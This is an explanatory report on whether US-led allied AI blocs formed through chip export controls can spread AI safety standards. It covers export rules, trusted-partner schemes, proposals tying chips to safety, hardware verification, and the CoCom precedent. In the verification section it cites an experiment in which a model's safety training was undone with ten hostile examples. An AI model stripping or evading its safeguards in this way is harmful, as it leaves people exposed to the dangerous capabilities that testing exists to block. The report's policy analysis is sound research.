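# Can allied AI blocs built on export controls spread shared safety standards?

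## What allied AI blocs are and what spreading safety standards would mean

An allied AI bloc is a group of countries that get easier access to advanced artificial intelligence technology because the country supplying it trusts them. In practice the supplier is the United States, because American firms dominate exports of the specialised chips that provide compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of the best of these chips to China, and it has since widened the restrictions several times, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Other countries now face controls that fall between free purchase and a ban, and the trusted countries face the lightest ones.

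Allied AI blocs have no single membership list. The Biden administration's January 2025 list named eighteen allies that would have essentially unrestricted access, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced that list. Its own grouping is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the minerals, energy and chips behind AI, which more than twenty countries have joined. Ten Pax Silica partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed to treat protecting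 critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Signing does not guarantee easy access. In the same week, a new US rule required a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the ten signatories, because of the risk of diversion (chips being passed on to a barred party).

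### How an export control works

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending an item, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The United States controls goods with both civilian and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations cover an enormous range of goods, but whether a covered item needs a licence depends on five facts, which BIS's *Part 732*, the how-to chapter of the regulations, lists in order: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does (financing a weapons project, for instance).

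Exporters classify their own goods using the Commerce Control List and are responsible for any mistakes. Each entry on the list has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. For most entries, exporters then check the Country Chart, a table of destinations and reasons for control, where an X in the relevant cell means that the shipment needs a licence. The controls on AI chips instead name groups of countries directly.

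Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the end user, meaning whoever will finally use the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a threat to US interests, so a chip that may go freely to one company may need a licence to go to another in the same country. The end use matters too, and even a buyer with a clean record cannot have the item for a prohibited purpose.

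Exporters do not always have to apply for a licence. A licence exception lets them ship, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need one, though generally not to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user, who then receives controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. Trusted-partner status mostly consists of arrangements like these. They are also where a government can most easily attach conditions, because a company that wants to fill a data centre will accept many of them to avoid repeated applications.

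American export rules also apply to American goods abroad and to many goods that no American firm made. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a foreign-made product generally comes under the regulations when controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed destinations such as Iran and North Korea. A German instrument worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American components would therefore be subject to the regulations if shipped to Iran but not if shipped to India. For some sensitive items the threshold is zero.

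The foreign direct product rule is the more important tool for AI chips. It covers an item made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the plant is itself the product of such technology. A chip made in Taiwan or South Korea can therefore come under US law even if it contains no American parts, because the factory uses machines built with American technology. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies regardless of destination.

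Export controls also cover know-how. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

### Why officials control chips, and why models are harder

Very few firms can make advanced chips or the equipment for making them. An EA Forum primer from the end of the Biden presidency, *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, places nearly all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the United States and a handful of friendly governments can restrict supply together. Unlike software, chips are also physical objects that customs officers can count and inspectors can, in principle, find again. The January 2025 framework relied on this when it gave most countries a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through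 2027.

In practice, companies have found ways around the controls. The October 2022 rule limited how fast exported chips could exchange data, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a version for China, the H800, that stayed below the limit but otherwise differed little from its best product. Chinese companies also bought chips through shell firms and third countries. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the thresholds and extended them to countries it thought likely to pass chips on to China.

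Renting chips was simpler still, and legal. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips in a foreign data centre that it could not have bought. BIS also held that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on an American server, provided they could not download the program or its code. Most people use the leading AI models this way, through a website or an app. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, covers this history. The rule of November 2026 tightens the rules for large data centres serving Chinese companies but leaves much of the older position in place. BIS's announcement (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI)" chips, using the term that US official documents have used for AI since the autumn.

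A model can also leave a country as a file, because its weights, the parameters that training produces, can be copied like any other data. Anyone who has them can run the model without its maker. BIS created a control category for the weights of powerful proprietary models in January 2025 and abolished it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category never covered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the regulations do not apply to software that its owner has published without restriction.

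Export controls can also take the form of an order to a single company. In June 2026 the US government told the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No export control had applied to the models before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the most likely legal basis is the Commerce Department's power to inform a company privately that it needs a licence. A chip exporter at least has a delivery address, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

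### Safety standards and security standards

A security standard keeps chips, models or data from being stolen, smuggled or used by barred parties. A safety standard covers what an AI system may do or how its developer must test it. Officials and companies often treat the two as the same, but a country can fully meet one while ignoring the other.

A data centre in a country with preferred access to American chips could meet every security standard while no safety standard applied to the models it runs. The operator might guard the site, screen every customer against the Entity List, report where each chip is, encrypt the model files against theft, and pass a yearly American inspection. The screened customers could still have full use of a new model that nobody has tested for whether it would help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen or break into a hospital's network, or for how it behaves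 when users leave it to work alone.

A laboratory can also fail in the opposite way. It might spend months on evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and delay the release until the results are good, but keep the model's weights on a badly protected server. Someone who copies the weights can then run the model without the laboratory's filters. Good security is valuable because it keeps safety measures in place after release, but it does not create them.

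The testing of Fable 5 is an example of the safety work that an allied bloc might spread. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in the weeks before the launch the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined the company's own staff in trying to defeat the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Such testing depends on people with the skill to run it and a developer willing to wait for it, and chip exports provide neither.

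"Standards" also has a third, commercial meaning, which confuses the debate. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that America can export its standards along with its technology. Its main examples are CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other programs. As a historical parallel, it cites the European mobile phone standard's victory over the American one. These standards let products work together, but a country can adopt them all without testing any AI models.

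Safety standards would spread through a trusted-partner bloc only if developers or operators in another country accepted testing or safety requirements they would not otherwise have adopted, and complied with them. This requires leverage over buyers, terms that include safety requirements, a way to check compliance, buyers who stay in the bloc, and rules that last.

### The two rival claims

Supporters of conditional access, which means supplying technology only to buyers that accept stated requirements, argue that the best technology draws countries into shared rules. The Biden administration's version relied on scarcity. According to a January 2025 Carnegie Endowment report, the administration reasoned that China could not yet meet its own demand for advanced chips, let alone export many, and that Huawei, its leading chip designer, did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad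 with its own advanced AI chips. A government that wanted a large AI industry therefore had no other supplier, and Washington could set terms. The main example was G42, an Emirati technology company. After months of negotiation, it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and in exchange it got Nvidia chips. Carnegie reports that Microsoft and the administration believed the deal also encouraged the Emirates to adopt security protocols and practices that responsible AI development requires. The concessions Carnegie names concern Chinese ties, so the case is better evidence that access can win political alignment and security than that it can win model testing.

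The Trump administration's supporters reach a similar conclusion by arguing for abundant exports. They argue that the country whose technology has the most users sets the norms, so America should sell widely, help with financing and attach security requirements to the sales. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, follows this approach. The America First Policy Institute wants the programme to grow, and it criticises the Biden framework for dictating too much and needlessly alienating allies such as Portugal.

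Critics argue that export restrictions encourage countries to buy elsewhere. Nvidia and the software company Oracle argued in 2025 that quotas and paperwork would give most of the world market to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Oracle called the Biden framework "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies stood to lose sales, and Carnegie Endowment calls some of the opposition self-serving, but the risk they describe does not depend on their motives. A buyer who fears being cut off has reason to cultivate a second supplier even if its chips are worse, and once the buyer switches, the American conditions no longer bind it. Resentment could also push countries to switch. The framework put almost two dozen NATO members and India in its middle tier, where terms that Washington saw as responsible could look like coercion. According to the EA Forum primer, Jeffrey Ding, a political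 scientist who studies technology competition, worries that if AI does not change society much within ten years, the controls will have split the supply chains, antagonised China and removed levers for governing AI multilaterally.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Even the case for leverage, as Carnegie relays it, includes the caveat that leverage may erode once China can make advanced chips at scale. Leverage may also be weaker for models than for chips, since a government that cannot get a comparable chip elsewhere can still download a capable open-weight model. The critics' prediction covers any burdensome condition, so it would apply to required safety tests as much as to required guards and customer lists, perhaps more if buyers see less benefit to themselves in the tests.

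### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS revises the chip thresholds and extends the controls to countries that it considers likely to re-export to China.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expands the Entity List.
- **13 January 2025:** The Biden administration announces the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, with three tiers of countries.
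- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the framework.
- **July 2025:** President Trump establishes the American AI Exports Program.
- **December 2025:** The State Department launches Pax Silica.
- **12 June 2026:** The US government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; it lifts the controls by 30 June.
- **Mid-November 2026:** Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration.
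- **19 November 2026:** The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect and formally rescinds most of the January 2025 framework.

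## The theory: when access to technology can buy safety commitments

A country that controls a scarce technology can set terms for its sale, but those terms will spread safety standards only if five conditions hold. The supplier must have something that buyers cannot easily replace (leverage). It must ask for safety, not only loyalty or protection against diversion (content). Somebody must be able to check that buyers comply (verification). Buyers must stay when a rival supplier makes them an offer (retention), and they must keep up the safety practices after the pressure ends (persistence). Even a supplier with a perfect monopoly will not spread safety standards if it asks only for guarded data centres.

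Economic pressure can succeed without full compliance. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) takes up the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that analysts should compare the outcome with what would have happened without the pressure, because targets almost never comply in full. For an AI bloc, that means comparing the testing a country does with the testing it would have done anyway. Close allies are therefore a poor test of whether access to technology can buy safety commitments. Britain, Japan and South Korea already belonged to a network of government AI safety institutes in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

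### A simple model of what a buyer will accept

The model below is an illustration, with no data behind its numbers. A buyer accepts a conditional offer if

V_A − c − rL ≥ V_B

Here V_A is the value of the conditional supply, c is the cost of meeting the conditions, r is the chance that the supplier later withdraws access, L is the loss if it does, and V_B is the value of the best alternative.

Suppose American chips and models are worth 100 to a country, and the best alternative, perhaps Chinese chips and open-weight models, is worth 70. The country sees a 10 per cent chance of losing access, which would mean a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 10. American technology is then worth 20 more than the alternative (100 − 10 − 70), and the supplier can impose conditions that reduce its value to the country by up to 20 before the country prefers the alternative.

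The 20 falls to 5 if the alternative improves from 70 to 85, or if the alternative stays at 70 but the chance of losing access rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Better Chinese chips and less predictable US policy can therefore have the same effect. If both happen, the result is −10, and the country refuses the offer even with no conditions attached.

Security and safety requirements must both come out of the same 20. If guards, customer screening and inspections cost the buyer 14, only 6 remains for testing models. If the total then shrinks to 5, it no longer covers even the security requirements, and a supplier government that worries most about diversion will probably drop the model tests before the guards.

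The supplier can also enlarge the total. Cheap finance raises V_A, and sending its own testers or paying for the tests lowers c. The supplier can lower r by acting predictably. A threat that it carries out only against rule-breakers does little harm to a compliant buyer. But the order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign users regardless of their conduct, which gives every buyer reason to raise its estimate of r.

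A buyer that signs and then skips the tests saves their cost, c, but adds some chance, d, that the supplier catches it and cuts it off. The buyer is better off complying only if c is no more than d × L. If L is 100 and testing costs 8, the chance of detection must be at least 8 per cent. Where inspectors can easily count guards and chips but cannot easily tell whether anyone tested a model, a buyer may sign both the security and testing requirements and obey only the security one.

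The model also assumes that governments make these calculations calmly. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models bargaining in a trade crisis where the threatened country has a social norm against giving in to coercion, so its public tolerates some shortage before blaming its leaders. In its solution, the concession equals half the difference between the political pressure on the two governments. The more hardship the public tolerates, the less its government concedes. Pressure on the coercing government also reduces the concession, so a chip company's loud complaints about lost sales weaken its own government's bargaining position. A government might refuse a condition costing 15, even if the calculation would justify accepting up to 20, because its voters would see acceptance as surrender.

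### Leverage: why a small rival matters

Economists call the rule behind this inequality a participation constraint. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use it to define power. In their model, a dominant country, or hegemon, makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which they must take certain costly actions or lose access to the inputs it controls. Its power over a firm is the difference between what the firm would earn with access, before meeting any demands, and what it would earn without access. The hegemon can increase this difference by improving its own inputs or by making the alternatives worse. The costly actions include payments, trade restrictions and political concessions. A duty to test AI models would be another. The model has no term for unpredictable withdrawal of access, so the rL in the illustration is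 an addition.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) finds that a hegemon gains most by threatening to cut several relationships at once, for example dollar payments together with semiconductors. The United States could bundle chips, cloud services and AI models in the same way. The drawback is that a buyer depending on one country for everything also loses more if that country cuts it off for an unrelated reason.

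A hegemon's leverage falls much faster than its market share. Suppose a country buys an input from the hegemon and from other suppliers, and can substitute between them fairly well (an elasticity of substitution of 3, chosen for illustration). With prices fixed, the standard formula implies that losing the hegemon's supply multiplies the input's cost by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the hegemon's share of spending. The cost is multiplied by about 4.5 at a share of 95 per cent, 2.6 at 85 per cent and 1.4 at 50 per cent. The hegemon therefore loses more leverage when its share falls from 95 to 85 per cent than when it falls from 85 to 50 per cent.

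In a June 2026 article for the International Monetary Fund, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that an alternative with only 10 per cent of the world market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a dominant power's coercion. Their example is Russia. After 2014 it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, and the financial sanctions of 2022 then hurt it less than many expected. Most of their evidence concerns finance. They name AI as a sector with similar economies of scale, but they do not measure American leverage in it.

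By this reasoning, American leverage from chips could fade long before a Chinese company matches Nvidia. Using that leverage may also speed its loss. The economists used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to the American chip controls by spending more on domestic research.

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who has proposed an agreement to tie chip sales to safety, gives the best reply. Chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon makes the last uncompetitive, so a frontier developer has to keep buying. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

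This reply works for countries that want to train the most advanced models, but less well for those that only want to use good ones. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that smaller open-weight models need only ordinary servers. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and he accepts that big gains in algorithmic efficiency would weaken his case.

### Content: what the supplier asks for

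A supplier with leverage will not necessarily use it to demand safety. In the economists' basic model, the hegemon wants only income. Their general model also lets it care about events abroad, so a government that feared a dangerous AI system being trained in another country could have reason to use its leverage to prevent this. Doing so would mean giving up other things it wants from the same buyers.

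Much of the policy advice in Washington concerns those other things. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment urged the administration to crack down on smuggling to China and to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". These aims compete with safety testing for the same 20 points.

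The counterargument is based on self-interest. The lawyer O'Keefe (2024) argues in *Chips for Peace* that if lax regulation could end in a global catastrophe, every state has an interest in a common minimum standard. Belfield adds a commercial motive. Countries that regulate their own AI developers will not want those developers to move to a "compute haven", which, like a tax haven, attracts companies with looser rules. They therefore have little reason to sell chips to one. This motive exists only if the supplier regulates at home. A government that does not require its own companies to run tests has no domestic rule to protect, and its demands on other countries will look like a way to hold them back.

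The supplier also has to know which safety standards to ask for. O'Keefe calls their exact content an open question and starts from the most widely accepted idea, testing models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous training runs, points out that without clear rules an inspector has nothing to measure compliance against.

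### Proposals that tie chips to safety

A technology club gives its members access to something outsiders do not get, on condition that they accept a set of rules. Several writers have designed such clubs for AI, often borrowing from the nuclear treaty system, in which countries must accept inspections to get access to civilian technology. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement followed in 2024. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a narrower plan in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

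| Proposal | What the recipient must do | Who checks | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Pass and enforce laws that license frontier models, AI firms and large data centres | An international organisation assesses the country; national regulators supervise firms | Members may bar its AI products and stop selling it chips |
| O'Keefe | Hold frontier AI to shared safety standards and help keep risky capabilities from non-members | A central body's experts, fellow members, and powerful members through intelligence and diplomacy | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
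| Belfield | Adopt an international agency's safeguards and track advanced chips | The agency | No large purchases of state-of-the-art chips |
| rebuilding.tech | Buy chips with certified security features | BIS certifies the chips; their makers supply the evidence | A lower annual limit on purchases |

Trager and colleagues give the most detail on what a country would have to write into law. A developer would need a licence to build a model above a threshold of computing operations, and would first have to tell the regulator about its training data and hardware. The developer or an outside party would then evaluate the risks. Firms that train with large amounts of compute would need their own licence, as would data centres with more than roughly 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres would have to account for their chips, protect the models they hold, and refuse service to unlicensed firms.

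Certifying countries instead of companies gives foreign inspectors fewer chances to learn trade secrets, because national regulators deal with the laboratories. A country without such a regulator could ask the international organisation to do the monitoring, which makes it easier to join.

The plan's most original feature is its enforcement. Normally, punishing a rule-breaker takes effort, and every government hopes another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification should require each member to put the trade restrictions into its own law. Punishment then happens by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues also accept that the club may have to start small and grow.

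O'Keefe puts more weight on what recipients get. Members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, and poorer members would help decide the form: subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash. In the acceptance model, this raises V_A, which offsets part of the burden of the safety requirement. O'Keefe warns that a member could collect chips and model weights and then leave. His scheme also relies on governments to police their own industries. He acknowledges that they may regulate national champions leniently, or may build frontier systems themselves and resist regulating them.

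Belfield's agreement would first give chips unique identifiers and a registry, then a documented chain of custody with random audits, then security features in the hardware. Chip supply would depend on safety safeguards only after these steps. He expects three objections: that the agreement will encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, that it divides the world into countries that may and may not have a powerful technology, and that it antagonises China. He answers that export controls already do all this and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way in. That answer assumes steady American policy, but Washington announced much broader controls four months after he wrote and abandoned them four months later.

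Burga's plan needs the least diplomacy, because BIS already has the legal power to attach conditions to exports. Companies in countries with a high risk of diversion could buy up to 200 advanced chips a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had features that reveal or prevent smuggling and misuse. Burga designed the plan for the American rules of early 2025, which the US government has since dropped, but the mechanism would work with other rules. It is the only one of the proposals that a government could adopt quickly, but it deals with security and sets no requirements for the models that run on the chips. The proposals with real safety requirements all need international bodies that do not exist.

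### Verification: what a chip can and cannot prove

Hardware checks reveal more about a chip's location than about anything else. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip uses a secret key to answer, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Burga writes that in practice the method narrows a chip's position to an area tens to hundreds of miles across. A smuggler can take the chip offline, but the lack of a reply alerts the supplier, and faking a reply would require extracting the key from each chip.

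In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a computer engineering review of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, a location check does not show who is using the chip, so it would miss remote rental to a barred company.

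Evidence about how chips are used is weaker. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, and Ansari reports that software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A counter inside the chip could record total computation, which would show whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering still needs research.

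The hardware feature that comes closest to addressing safety is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. In principle, it could sign a statement that a developer ran a specific safety evaluation on a specific model and got a certain result, without revealing the model. Ansari judges that this, too, is at the research stage for governance purposes. The H100's sealed environment does not cover work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

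Even a perfect version would prove only that the test took place, not that it was a good test. Al Ramiah and colleagues stress that evaluations for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought of. A model can also change after it passes. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, for less than 20 cents. Hardware might detect a change to the model file, but somebody would still have to test the new version. A copy that runs on older chips would escape the system, and an attacker may need to break into only one protected device to extract the model, according to Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

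Buyers worry that a chip that reports to Washington could also be used against them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which discusses American domestic policy, argues that on-chip monitoring would be a government-mandated security vulnerability at the very least, and at worst a back door for surveillance. A foreign government has more reason to object. Some designs also let the supplier disable chips remotely. This would strengthen enforcement, but it increases the loss L that a buyer faces if relations sour, because the buyer could lose the chips it already owns as well as future deliveries. If L rises from 100 to 150 in the acceptance model, the 20 falls to 15.

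Aarne and Petrie propose ways to make such hardware trustworthy to countries that distrust one another. An international body would approve a design open to expert review, monitor the factories and keep a registry of chips. Two rival blocs could each build a security processor, with every output passing through both, so that neither could hide a back door from the other. Inspectors would take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could come fairly quickly, but high assurance would take time.

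Until then, people have to check model safety. Inspectors can already visit data centres but cannot watch them continuously, and independent testers can examine a model if its developer lets them in. The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would judge whether a country's regulator achieves results, much as the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, assesses governments. Its assessors would still need access and expertise, and they would more easily catch a regulator that does nothing than one that runs weak tests.

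### Retention: why buyers build alternatives

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's theory of fragmentation explains why buyers may leave even a generous supplier. In their model, governments first set policy for their own industries, for instance by subsidising a domestic alternative or restricting the foreign product. The hegemon then makes its demands, and finally firms produce. Governments therefore choose their policies knowing that the demands are coming.

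In the basic version, the hegemon demands as much as it can without making firms better off refusing. Cooperation then leaves the other country no better off than its own alternative would, so its government can gain only by improving that alternative. Because the alternative becomes more productive as more local firms use it, the government's best policy is to subsidise the domestic product and ban the foreign one. When every government does this, the hegemon loses all its power, and everyone ends up worse off than if no hegemon had made demands.

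The economists call total separation an extreme outcome of a simplified model. In their general model, countries still tend to move away from what the hegemon controls. One country's withdrawal can also lead others to withdraw, because a shared system is worth less when it has fewer users.

The economists propose that the hegemon limit itself. Suppose access is worth 100 to another country and its domestic alternative is worth 70. If the hegemon takes the full 30, the country gains nothing by staying. If the hegemon binds itself to take only 10, the country keeps 90 and has a reason to stay. In the model, a hegemon that commits to a small enough share ends up better off than one that makes no commitment. For an AI bloc, such a commitment would mean published terms that do not change without warning, and perhaps a joint body that could overrule the strongest member. O'Keefe also suggests procedures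 to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful states. The economists do not explain how a government can make such a promise believable when its successor can cancel it.

Another difficulty, Gomes argues, is that restricted users with no approved alternative turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and models on private machines, where nobody can see them. His evidence shows that evasion happens. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used banned AI tools, but it covers workplace rules, so it is weak evidence of how governments respond to export terms. None of this evidence covers a country that has refused a safety requirement.

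Gomes expects more activity to stay visible if restrictions come with an approved alternative, such as monitored cloud services at subsidised prices. Removing the controls would also cause problems for the supplier. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that too much control would shut American companies out of major markets, while largely lifting controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue.

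### Persistence: what survives the pressure

In the economists' models, a firm complies because access is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Without the threat of losing access, the firm no longer has that reason to comply, so a safety practice will last only if something else sustains it.

Domestic law is one possible way to make safety commitments last. A country that has passed a licensing act and staffed a regulator may keep both after its chip supplier loses interest. Trager and colleagues rely on this when they ask members to write the trade restrictions into law, but they acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow, and that the departure of a few large markets could break the arrangement.

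Commercial demand can also lead companies to adopt standards. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. Burga reports that all the major American cloud companies now offer storage that meets the standard and advertise it to customers. But fewer buyers will pay for testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, because that mostly protects other people, while secure storage protects the customer's own data.

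Safety certificates might still spread if large markets required them. In the economists' account, when the United States pressed European countries to drop 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, the equipment became less attractive elsewhere too, because a telecommunications network is worth more the more widely others adopt it. Trager and colleagues propose a ban on AI products from uncertified countries, which would have a similar effect because a developer would need certification to sell in the markets that imposed the ban, even if nobody threatened its chip supply.

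All of these plans face a timing problem. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering needs 18 months to four years of development and then about four more years to become widespread. Had work begun when he published in April 2026, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Chip manufacturing is also becoming less concentrated, which makes such rules harder to enforce, and O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined. A supplier that wants to use its leverage while it lasts will therefore have to check model safety through inspectors, testers and national regulators.

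## CoCom: allied controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. In the 1980s, American officials also offered easier licensing to countries outside the committee that adopted similar controls, much as a trusted-partner bloc does now. Several countries accepted and changed their rules, but the new rules were about keeping goods from the Soviet Union, not about safety standards.

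### How the committee worked

CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement. Seven governments (the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg) settled its framework in secret in November 1949, and it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. West Germany, Japan and six other countries had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia later brought the membership to seventeen. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, members had no legal duty to attend or follow the committee's decisions. West German officials told the Office that CoCom would probably collapse if governments made it a formal body, because parliaments would then have to debate the embargo in public.

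CoCom members kept three lists of controlled goods: munitions, atomic energy and industrial. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which covered "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses), such as computers and jet engines. Some of these could be exported to the Soviet bloc only if the committee made an exception, and others only in limited quantities. A few could be exported freely as long as the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them.

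A French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Moscow first applied to its own government. If the government approved, its delegate took the case to the weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block the sale. In 1977, members rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests for exceptions, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. American companies also applied often, and received about half of the exceptions the committee approved between 1971 and 1975.

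Each government enforced the rules on its own companies, and the committee had no way to punish a government that did not. A member could openly override a decision by citing its national interest, but a State Department official counted only about a dozen such cases in thirty years. Keeping a sale off the agenda was easier. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) gives the example of the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker that asked in 1976 to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then relented because France was already selling similar machines there. CoCom still blocked the sale, since France had never brought its own exports to the committee and would not admit to them.

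CoCom had few means of catching violators. In the 1980s it had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

### What held the members together

American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. But by 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had grown to $2.5 billion, and the United States never carried out the threat. Instead, it often approved allies' requests for exceptions, which gave the president grounds for continuing the aid.

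CoCom outlived this leverage by almost forty years because its members wanted some of its controls, and those were mostly the ones that lasted. The Office of Technology Assessment's researchers found nobody in the West German or French governments who questioned controls on military technology. Japan found the list convenient because it gave Tokyo a polite reason to refuse Chinese and Soviet requests for sensitive equipment. Members were less attached to restrictions on ordinary industrial goods. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. In 1954, with the war over and Europeans keen to trade, members cut it from 265 items to 170.

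Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the leading political study of CoCom, emphasizes Washington's behavior more than its power. Mastanduno argues that the allies cooperated best when the United States limited the controls to goods of real military value and held its own exporters to them. They cooperated less when it asked for exceptions for itself, as in the 1970s, or pressed for general economic warfare. The Office of Technology Assessment's findings fit this view. Besides filing so many requests, the United States had the worst record of meeting the committee's deadlines, and some allies suspected that it was delaying their sales to help American competitors.

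A declassified CIA paper gives other reasons for the loosening of controls up to 1979. The Soviet Union could make more of the controlled goods itself, there were more suppliers outside CoCom, and many members wanted to profit from détente. Better American leadership would not have changed the first two, so American leadership can explain only part of the decline.

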